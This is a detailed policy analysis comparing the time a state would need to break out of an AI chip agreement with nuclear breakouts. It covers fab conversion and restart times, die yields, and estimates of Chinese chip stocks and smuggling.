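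| Line on the day of withdrawal | First AI chips at TSMC's pace | First AI chips at SMIC's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Already making AI chips | Days | Days |
| Phone chips, with a proven AI design for the same process | 3 months | 8 months |
| Phone chips, with an untried AI design and production started before test results | 4 to 6 months | 9 to 11 months |
| Phone chips, with an untried AI design and production started after test results | 7 to 9 months | 17 to 19 months |
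| Chips at 14 or 16 nanometres | More than 3 years | More than 2½ years |

The times for older nodes come from companies that developed the process themselves. Copying a working process should be faster, and chipmakers do this routinely. Intel and TSMC perfect a process at one fab and then reproduce its machines and settings at others, a method called "copy exactly". China may be doing something similar. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its two latest 7-nanometre processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

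A fab's official node can also understate what its machines can do. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings. One makes advanced chips and is under US sanctions, while the other can import machines freely because it officially runs only older processes. An overhead track carries wafers between them, so in practice they can work as a single fab. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told the US Congress that several new SMIC sites publicly described as 28-nanometre were moving well below that. Inspectors who relied on a site's declared node might therefore get much less than the years of warning they expected, and would do better to count its machines.

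Memory fabs differ because their whole process is designed to make memory cells. Converting one to make processors would mean replacing much of its equipment, and a state would have little reason to do that because AI chips also need HBM. Even switching from ordinary memory to HBM takes extra tools. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary lines as of September 2025. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT would go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

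### Why large dies fail more often

When a fab moves from phone chips to AI chips, it gets far fewer working dies from each wafer. AI dies are bigger, so fewer fit and each is more likely to contain a defect.

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres will have D × A defects on average. The chance that it has none is the yield:

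yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI uses the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these dies work, the defect density, D, is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies, which are close to the largest that lithography machines can print, would work.

The table extends this example to two Ascend dies, using the same defect density. The counts are for a 300-millimetre wafer and exclude the incomplete dies around its edge.

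| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The Ascend 950 and the older 910C each use two dies, but a wafer would supply about 25 950s and only 7 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to get more chips from each wafer. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

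Die size also explains two conflicting judgements from TechInsights. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 worked for phone processors but would not be viable for data-centre chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. *The $100 Billion Question*, however, suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields. Huawei took this approach with the 950.

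The formula is a simplification, because defects can cluster and manufacturers can switch off the damaged part of some faulty dies and sell them as slower chips. The 70 per cent is Epoch AI's assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Still, outside estimates of AI chip yields are in the same range. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays a forecast of 30 per cent for the end of 2025, and Tom's Hardware gives about 20 per cent for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC.

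Every phone wafer also gives engineers practice in reducing defects, and a lower defect density helps large dies the most. If SMIC halved D, the yield of the phone die in the example would rise from 70 to 84 per cent, while the yield of the 800-square-millimetre die would almost triple, from 12 to 35 per cent. An agreement that let a fab keep making phone chips would therefore let it keep improving at AI chips, whereas North Korea got no comparable practice from its frozen plants.

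### How SMIC divides its 7-nanometre wafers

SMIC already makes phone processors and AI chips on the same process. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Huawei's Kirin 9030 and its latest Ascend chips both use N+3. According to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware, the earlier Kirin 9000S and Ascend 910B came from the same SMIC fab, which could not make enough of both, so Huawei gave priority to the Ascend. *The impact of the US chip ban is widening* (Yang, 2025) relays a later report that the Chinese government was intervening in SMIC's allocation to favour Huawei.

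These reports show that a company or a government can move wafers from phones to AI, but they don't include how long the change took. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that Ascend dies used only a small share of SMIC's capacity, because the smaller phone dies made better business sense, and that this "can change quickly". SMIC could plausibly make the decision and start the first wafers quickly, but the chips would still come out a full production cycle later.

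The Ascend share is hard to estimate because figures for SMIC's total capacity differ so much. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called the first figure conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that put China's output of such chips at under 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026. The lower figure looks more consistent with Tom's Hardware's figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nanometres and below. Morgan Stanley forecast 7,000 wafers a month for 2025, mostly for Ascend chips, which would be about a sixth of the higher capacity estimate or more than a third of the lower one.

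Estimates of the number of chips are no more settled:

| Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 Ascend chips | Public reports cited by Just Security |
| 2025 | 805,000 Ascend chips | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million Ascend dies | Huawei's plan, as reported by Gulf News |
| 2026 | 1.5 million Ascend chips | Epoch AI |

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warned that its figure would be too low if SMIC moved production from phones to AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues' figure for 2025 includes many dies that TSMC had made. For 2026, the plan described in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* counted about 1.6 million dies, including some already in storage. Most current Ascend chips contain two dies, so the plan would supply only about 800,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates nearly twice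 as many, 1.5 million chips, which it equates to 880,000 H100s.

About 1.07 million of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s. Making them would take around 3,500 wafers a month at the 35 per cent yield in the example, or around 6,200 at Cambricon's 20 per cent. Even if China's total 7-nanometre capacity is only 20,000 wafers a month, most of it is left for phone processors and other companies' chips, and a government could reassign much of that capacity.

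Analysts disagree about whether more wafers would help. Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate limit than chip design. Epoch AI, as well as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, think Huawei will run short of high-bandwidth memory first. If they are right, a sudden switch would produce more processor dies than there is memory for.

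### What the switch would cost in phones

One wafer can produce either 321 working Kirin phone processors or enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, so making each AI chip means giving up about 13 phone processors. At Cambricon's yield, the number would be about 22. These figures ignore packaging losses.

An Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of an H100, so a state would need about 320,000 of them to get 160,000 H100-equivalents. Making them would mean giving up 4 to 7 million phone processors. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so the loss would be noticeable but not crippling. At 10,000 wafers a month, the fab could start all the wafers within five to ten weeks, so most of the wait would come from the cycle time. A state that wanted ten times as much compute would have to give up 40 to 70 million phone processors, and starting the wafers would take longer than the cycle time.

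The financial loss would be modest. Phone chips brought in 17 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $500 million of $3 billion, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). That includes chips made on older processes, which the switch would not affect. Consumer electronics brought in another 44 per cent, but most of those chips probably come from older lines as well. AI chips would also earn money, and Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei makes more from selling servers than phones.

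SMIC already moves capacity between products for commercial reasons. Its co-chief executive said the company had adjusted its allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing fastest (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related products he mentioned were memory, controller and similar supporting chips, so this is weak evidence about how easily SMIC could switch its most advanced lines.

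Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that China could give up Huawei's phone processors fairly painlessly, because other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, get theirs from TSMC. This argument is good in ordinary times but much weaker after China withdraws from the agreement. Other members might well cut off TSMC's sales to China, and phone makers that had relied on Taiwan would then want SMIC's wafers just as the government was taking them for AI. The shortage would hurt less because people can keep their old phones for another year or two. North Korea faced no such trade-off in 2002, when its reactor was idle and the oil it had received for keeping it shut had already stopped.

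### Nuclear plants that never stopped

This contrast does not hold for every nuclear site, because some never stopped running either. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz ran throughout the 2015 deal with a full staff and a permitted product, so it resembles a commercial fab much more closely than Yongbyon's frozen reactor does. Natanz makes the nuclear precedent look even faster, because Iran began enriching to 60 per cent four days after announcing that it would, whereas North Korea needed at least eight weeks to restart its reactor.

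Natanz could change its product quickly because uranium already enriched for a permitted purpose could go back into the centrifuges and be enriched further for the forbidden one. A fab that switches from phone chips to AI chips keeps its staff, machines and experience, but it has to start again with blank wafers.

Natanz is therefore a good comparison for a line that already makes AI chips under monitoring, where the half-finished wafers are valuable to a state that breaks out. For a line that makes phone chips, a closer nuclear comparison is a running reactor that has just received fresh fuel. Its operators have nothing to repair or restart, but they must wait more than a year for the plutonium at Yongbyon's rate of production.

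## Restarting a fab that has been shut down

An agreement could also stop a production line, as the Agreed Framework stopped the reactor at Yongbyon. Scher and colleagues' draft would stop any AI chip production that inspectors could not track. A state that withdrew would then have to restart the line before it could make anything, so the comparison with Yongbyon is much more direct in this case.

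Earthquakes, fires and power cuts have stopped several fabs, though no treaty ever has. The owners usually publish the dates because customers and investors want them. A fab that has been idle for a few weeks can typically start processing wafers again within about a month. How several years of idleness would affect an advanced line is mostly guesswork.

### What stopping does to a fab

A shutdown damages the wafers in production first. A consultant told Singal (2026), in *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop*, that a wafer may go through 1,000 steps over several months. Many of those steps can't be delayed. A freshly cleaned surface starts to oxidise in air, so the next layer has to go on soon. If the power fails while a wafer is inside a furnace or a plasma chamber, the wafer often has to be scrapped. Fortune (2026) puts the cost to Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, at $20,000 per wafer.

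An owner with some warning can avoid much of this loss. When Samsung faced a threatened 18-day strike in May 2026, it began a "warm-down". TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026) describes this as feeding in fewer new wafers and cooling the equipment gradually. Samsung also removed about 15,000 wafer storage pods from the transport system on its memory lines. The two sides settled before the strike began. A treaty would probably give more notice than a union. If the owner stopped starting wafers one full production cycle before the deadline, the line would be empty by then and nothing would be lost.

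The building also needs attention. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power, gas and water to the chipmaker NXP's two fabs in Austin, Texas. According to NXP, the clean rooms, where filters keep dust off the wafers, normally stay within one degree of a set temperature. During the shutdown they became far colder, and copper pipes burst in the air-handling units. Workers had to cut the units out, remove part of the roof and lower replacements in by crane.

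Water and gases cause slower problems. Fabs rinse wafers in ultrapure water, which stays pure only while it circulates through filters and ultraviolet lamps. Standing water picks up material from the pipes and grows bacteria, so operators have to flush and test the system before using it again. Some process gases are poisonous or catch fire in air, and staff must purge them from the pipes before a long stop. NXP kept about 20 people at each site around the clock while production was stopped, partly to monitor the chemical and gas tanks.

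Engineers restart the machines last, because they can't test them until the air and the safety systems are right. At NXP, where each fab has just under 1,000 machines, engineers powered up each one, measured the particles it shed and certified it for production. Many fabs also run test wafers through a restarted machine and check the results before using it for production. NXP shut down its fabs on 15 February, brought more staff back into the clean rooms on 27 February, and was still checking the safety of the buildings in mid-March.

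### How long recoveries have taken

The table gives the best-documented recoveries, from the shortest to the longest. Intervals count from the day the fab stopped.

| Fab | Cause | Stopped | Production resumed | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Earthquake | 28 July 2026 | – | By 4 August (7 days) |
| Sony, Kumamoto | Earthquake | 28 July 2026 | 4 August (7 days) | Expected by mid-August (2½ weeks) |
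| Toshiba, Oita | Earthquake | 22 January 2022 | 14 February (23 days) | 28 February (37 days) |
| Samsung, Austin | Power cut | 16 February 2021 | About mid-March (nearly a month) | 90 per cent on 31 March (43 days) |
| Renesas, Naka | Fire | 19 March 2021 | 17 April (29 days) | 24 June (97 days) |
| Sony, Kumamoto | Earthquakes | Mid-April 2016 | Planned for 21 May (5 weeks) | Expected by end of July (15 weeks) |

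Samsung's Austin fab is the closest of these to a deliberate shutdown, since the company knew the power cut was coming and had time to prepare. Recovery still took longer than outsiders expected. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Restart to Take at Least One More Week* relayed their forecast on 21 February, and the fab took more than five weeks from then to reach 90 per cent. In Samsung Electronics' *Q1 FY2021 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), executives said about 71,000 wafers were affected and estimated the damage at 300 to 400 billion won. EMSNow had reported early on that no wafers were damaged. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the 71,000 include wafers that the fab would have started but couldn't.

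The fire at Renesas's Naka fab in Japan destroyed about 600 square metres of the clean room, which The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at Automotive Semiconductor Factory* estimates was 5 per cent of its area. Renesas still had to clean the whole room and replace its air filters, and suppliers and builders sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help, according to Evertiq's *Renesas resumes operations at fire damaged facility*. Production resumed at just under 10 per cent of capacity. Evertiq's *Renesas’ Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May* reported that Renesas then planned to reach full capacity by the end of that month, but it reached only 88 per cent. The last replacement machine, a wafer polisher, arrived on 27 May, and Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) dates full recovery to the evening of 24 June. More than two thirds of the 97 days between the fire and full recovery therefore came after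 production resumed.

Sony's plant at Kumamoto, also in Japan, makes image sensors for cameras, and earthquakes have stopped it twice. In 2016 the damage was mainly on the upper floors. According to a company notice reproduced in Sony Addict's *Status of Sony Group Manufacturing Operations Affected by 2016 Kumamoto Earthquakes* (2016), the clean rooms and wafer-processing machines below had escaped significant damage. But aftershocks continued and inspections took time, and Sony said in a later notice, copied by Image Sensors World (2016), that wafer processing would begin to restart on 21 May. At the end of July, Sony told investors that it expected to be starting wafers at the full rate that month, a month earlier than forecast.

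The same plant recovered much faster in 2026. Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility after earthquake* (2026) reports a staged restart after one week. TSMC's nearby fab recovered even faster. Chen's *TSMC* (2026) reports that its utilities were working normally a day after the earthquake and that engineers were inspecting and calibrating the machines. By 4 August the fab was fully back to normal, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Recalibration alone therefore seems to take days when a fab keeps its power, clean air and machines.

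Some of these dates refer to wafers going into the fab, but breakout depends on when chips come out. Sony's "full utilization" referred to wafer input, and Toshiba's *Impact of Earthquakes in the Kyushu Area* (2022) likewise dates its restart from the day wafer input resumed. If the wafers in the fab have been lost, chips start coming out again only after a full production cycle. Samsung's chip-design division still expected the Austin outage to affect it in the second quarter of 2021, when the fab itself was back to normal.

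### Idle, cold and stripped lines

How fast a state could restart a halted line would depend largely on the condition the agreement had left it in. An *idle* line makes nothing, but its owner keeps the power on, the air filtered and the water moving. A *cold* line still has its machines, but its owner has switched off the services that keep them ready for use. A *stripped* line has lost some or all of its machines.

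For planned maintenance, NXP normally takes about a week to idle a fab safely and two weeks to restart it. North Korea's nuclear freeze allowed maintenance. If an agreement on fabs banned production but also allowed full maintenance, including test wafers, an idle fab might be only two weeks from making chips again.

Keeping a line idle costs money, though, and a commercial owner has little reason to pay for one it may never use. Sony's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter Ended June 30, 2016* (2016) records 8.1 billion yen, or $78 million, in idle-facility costs at its earthquake-hit sites in a single quarter. Unless a government paid, the owner would probably switch the line off or sell the machines. If a government paid to keep a banned line ready to restart for years, the other members might reasonably ask why.

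The closest example to a deliberate halt of advanced lines is Samsung's. In late 2024, TrendForce relayed a report that the company had shut more than 30 per cent of its 4-, 5- and 7-nanometre lines at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, to save money because orders were weak. By February 2025 Samsung had lifted the shutdown and planned to reach full capacity from June, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Ramp up Foundry Production* (2025). Those four months are weak evidence of how fast engineers could have restarted the lines, because Samsung was matching its pace to demand. The rest of the site also kept running, so Samsung had trained staff and working machines of the same kind nearby, which a state that had to halt all its advanced lines would lack.

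Outages of a few weeks are poor evidence of what it takes to restart a line that has been shut down for years. Over that time, seals dry out, pumps seize and moisture gets into vacuum chambers. People also leave, and some of what they know about getting good wafers out of a particular set of machines isn't written down. This doesn't necessarily ruin a fab, but the repairs would come on top of the weeks of testing that NXP needed after a much shorter stop.

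Renesas reopened a fab at Kofu, Japan, after more than nine years, but most of what it opened was new. Renesas announced that it had closed the site in October 2014, decided in May 2022 to reopen it and started operations in April 2024. The old lines processed 150- and 200-millimetre wafers, while the new one processes 300-millimetre wafers. Data Center Dynamics reports that Renesas spent about 90 billion yen ($587 million) on a new clean room and the latest equipment, and that the refurbishment took a year.

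Kofu is therefore a guide to restarting a fab whose production lines have been removed, and it took almost two years from decision to opening. CNAS gives two to four years for building a new fab, so reusing an empty building saves some time but perhaps not much. It also helped that Renesas was making power semiconductors, which are far simpler than AI chips, and could buy its machines on the open market.

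Under an agreement, inspectors could stop a fab without stripping it completely, but they would have to remove every machine of some indispensable type, such as the lithography machines that print the finest layers. The state would then have to wait for someone to supply new ones. Removing only a few machines would reduce output without stopping it, because a large fab has several machines for most jobs. For the same reason, the Naka line ran at 88 per cent while Renesas was still starting up its last replacement machine.

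### Why these outages are an imperfect guide

Emergency recoveries could be slower or faster than a restart after a treaty. They could be slower because the owners had to repair damage, such as burnt clean rooms and burst pipes, that a fab shut down in good order would not have, and most had no chance to prepare. They could be faster because the owners had their whole workforce on the payroll and suppliers who wanted to help, while a state that had just broken an agreement might have neither. Renesas would presumably have taken much longer without those 1,600 people.

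Most of the fabs were also well behind the leading edge. Austin's most advanced chips were 14- and 11-nanometre, according to EMSNow, and Naka mainly made microcontrollers for cars. Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, told Singal that after a seven-day strike, a 28-nanometre fab could take two weeks to return to full production and a 3-nanometre fab four to six weeks. A 7-nanometre line would presumably fall somewhere between. Tom's Hardware cites another analyst's forecast that Samsung's lines would need two to three weeks after an 18-day strike, but the strike never happened, so the forecast wasn't tested.

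Advanced fabs can recover quickly from a brief shock. After the 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, where TSMC makes its most advanced chips, chipmakers reportedly had around 70 per cent of the affected machines working within ten hours. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restart a fab, but those machines had stopped only briefly, and restarting them after a long shutdown may be harder.

### Compared with a small graphite reactor

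Yongbyon's reactor tolerates much more imprecision and dirt than a chip fab does. It follows a design Britain used in the 1950s, in which carbon dioxide cools uranium metal rods that sit in channels through a stack of graphite blocks. The reactor's parts have to fit to within a millimetre or a fraction of one, while the layers of a 7-nanometre chip have to line up to within a few nanometres, which is roughly a hundred thousand times finer. A little dust on a fuel rod doesn't affect the plutonium inside it, but one particle can ruin a die.

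For the same reason, a government would gain less by cutting corners at a fab than at a reprocessing plant. According to Zhang, North Korean staff took risks to restart the reprocessing plant quickly in 2009, and this did not reduce the quality of the plutonium. A government could order a fab to skip some of NXP's safety checks, which would save days or perhaps weeks. But if the fab skipped calibration, it would produce mostly scrap, and its staff might not find out until the wafers were finished.

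Age matters more for a fab than for a nuclear site. Plutonium from a reactor of 1950s design is as useful in a bomb as plutonium from a newer one, but a chip line shut down for eight years would restart with an eight-year-old process, while any country still making chips would have newer ones.

Neglect, however, does similar damage at both kinds of site. A fab that has been shut down could easily decay as Yongbyon's fuel plant did, so the reactor's quick restart is better evidence about a maintained fab than a neglected one.

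Restarting such a line would be a fairly small part of the wait for chips. At SMIC's pace, two weeks to restart an idle line plus eight months to make the chips comes to about eight and a half months, assuming a proven design. The first wafers might finish sooner because they would move through an empty fab with no queues. If a cold line needed six weeks, as Austin roughly did, the total would be about nine and a half months.

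Halting a line would still make a large difference if it had been making AI chips under monitoring. If the line had been emptied under the agreement, the state would have no part-finished wafers and would have to wait a whole production cycle for new chips, however quickly its engineers got the machines working. North Korea would have been in much the same position without its old fuel rods.

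## Stored nuclear material and stocks of chips

North Korea's old fuel rods shortened its breakout because the slow step, producing plutonium in a reactor, was already complete. The plutonium in the 8,000 or so stored rods had taken four or five years of reactor operation to produce. By North Korea's account, reprocessing the rods took less than six months.

Iran had already removed most of the U-238 from its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 993 are U-238, and Iran had only about 4 of those left to remove to reach 90 per cent. The 440 kilograms that the IAEA could not account for in November 2025 would contain about 264 kilograms of U-235, enough for roughly ten of the agency's significant quantities.

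A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, but it does not stop a state from using a stock of nuclear material. North Korean staff cut the seals on the spent-fuel pond in a day. Moving the material abroad works much better. Before the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and it would have had to repeat all that enrichment to replace it.

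A fab has no store comparable to the spent fuel in the pond at Yongbyon. It keeps blank wafers, which are more like natural uranium, and wafers in process, which amount to a few months of output. Finished wafers leave for packaging and most of the chips end up in data centres, so any comparable stock is more likely to be outside the fab.

### Chips in monitored data centres

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take weeks or months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations, but the two measures usually agree because most chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

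The stock tripled in 2025, so companies sold about 13 million of those 20 million H100-equivalents in a single year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in new capacity at about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held, the total would be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google and about 1.1 million, just over 5 per cent of the world total, to all Chinese companies combined. These figures exclude smuggled chips and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chipmakers' unsold inventory.

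For breakout, where chips are located matters more than who owns them, because a government can seize chips on its own soil even if a foreign company owns them, but can't seize those its own companies hold abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, installed NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. China could not count on these rented chips in a breakout, because the host countries could disconnect them.

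A state that expelled the inspectors would still gain a lot of computing power from the chips inside its borders, and it could use them almost at once because they already have power, cooling and networking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. By the arithmetic in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty bans a training run, in about 17 minutes.

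China's chips may be less concentrated than America's, which would make a very large training run harder to organise. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Inspectors could control a data centre more tightly than the IAEA controlled the pond at Yongbyon. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals for AI agreements and expect that inspectors could keep monitored sites within the rules. Inspectors could watch what the chips do, check that suspect hardware stays switched off and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site from a single point. This is plausible while the state accepts inspectors, but once it has expelled them, whoever holds the building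 can turn the power back on. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out conflicts over sovereignty, which are the main problem in a breakout.

A lock inside the chip would be harder to get around. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches, and three include firmware that stops a chip working unless its owner keeps renewing its licence. Nobody can switch off plutonium from abroad in this way. However, the state would have the locked chips and perhaps years to look for a way past the lock.

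Removing the chips would be more certain but much harder to negotiate. North Korea had no everyday use for its spent fuel, whereas a country's data centres serve its businesses and citizens. The country would lose those services as soon as its chips were removed, even if it never intended to break the agreement.

### Finished dies in storage

Huawei has had a stock of chip dies that more closely resembles spent fuel. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, while SMIC was still building up production. TSMC had already fabricated the dies, so only adding memory, packaging and installation remained. An Ascend 910C needs two dies and is rated at roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the full stock would have matched the rated performance of about 1.1 million H100s.

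In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Going by their production figures, a good part of it was probably left at the end of that year. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips would have used 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if all of those dies came from TSMC, 700,000 to 900,000 should have remained, apart from any that Huawei ruined in packaging. That is enough to make chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Huawei planned to use stored dies in 2026, so the stock may be empty by now.

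Such a store is easy to lock up and easy to hide. 2.9 million dies of this size contain about 1.5 cubic metres of silicon, and they need no power or cooling in storage. Inspectors who knew where the dies were could seal them in a room or take them away in a truck. If Huawei had not declared them, inspectors could not detect them from satellite images or electricity records. However, a die is useless without high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China.

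### Wafers in process

Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 implies a large stock of unfinished wafers. If every chip started as a blank wafer at SMIC and took eight months to finish, about 590,000 H100-equivalents would be in production at any time. If production took three months, as at TSMC, the figure would be 220,000.

A state could not use this stock all at once. If the fab kept running, the stock would come out at about 2,400 H100-equivalents a day, and the last of it would arrive eight months after withdrawal.

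Inspectors could not seal half-finished wafers for years, as they did the fuel rods, because many manufacturing steps must be done soon after the previous one. They could count the wafers, since fabs track each one, and an agreement could limit how many AI wafers a fab has in process. But a government that had decided to withdraw from the agreement would be very unlikely to let inspectors into the clean room to scrap the wafers still in process.

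### Smuggled and undeclared chips

China also has chips that American export controls were supposed to keep out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the model's median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. After a discount for false or exaggerated allegations, this gives a median of 530,000. The second starts with the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each one sells, which gives 700,000. The two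 results are close but not fully independent, because some cases appear in both.

Two cases account for most of the alleged total: servers made by the American company Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). The Megaspeed case now looks weaker. NVIDIA could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a late 2025 audit, but Grunewald reports that NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would be about 40 per cent lower.

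Other evidence suggests that Epoch AI's median is too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, from its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. At about 1 kilowatt each, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the total may include chips that arrived in 2026. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to identify likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

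If China joined an agreement, its government could still declare smuggled chips and put them under monitoring like any others. Smuggling the chips breaks American law, but Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal. Only the chips the government left undeclared would help it cheat, and it could use those before withdrawing from the agreement.

Inspectors can't lock or remove chips they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, a size that holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. To keep 660,000 H100-equivalents in data centres below that size, China would need at least 66 sites. Hiding them all would be hard, but a serious violation would require only a small part of the stock. A single site just below 10 megawatts would hold more than 600 times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would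 allow outside monitoring.

Some chips are in known storage but not yet installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200s were stored in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock would be nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Beijing could take the chips at any time, but it would need data centres to put them in. Installation takes time even when a building is ready. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

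### The closest match to spent fuel

The table compares these stocks for China, using Huawei's expected production in 2026 as the yardstick. The dates differ, and some chips may appear in more than one row.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Months of Huawei's 2026 output | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.1 million | 15 | Expel inspectors and load new software |
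| Smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 4 to 22 | None, if already running |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 8 | Installation |
| Wafers in process, 2026 | 590,000 | 8 | Rest of production, then installation |
| TSMC dies left at the end of 2025 | About 300,000 | 4 | Memory, packaging and installation |

Installed chips are the closest equivalent to North Korea's fuel rods. In both cases, a state has already done years of work, the result is at a site that inspectors know, and the state can take it by expelling the inspectors. Stored dies resemble spent fuel more literally because they still need processing, but there are fewer of them and finishing them requires scarce memory. Installed chips need no further manufacturing, so seizing them is more like seizing weapons-grade uranium.

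Chips can also be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. A data centre that has finished one training run can start another with the same chips, so a state with a small stock can still do a large amount of computation if it has enough time.

A state that seizes its installed stock of chips may not need its fabs at first. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting the chips it rented abroad. Huawei would need about two years to make that many at its 2026 rate. A project that needs 160,000 H100-equivalents would hardly depend on new production.

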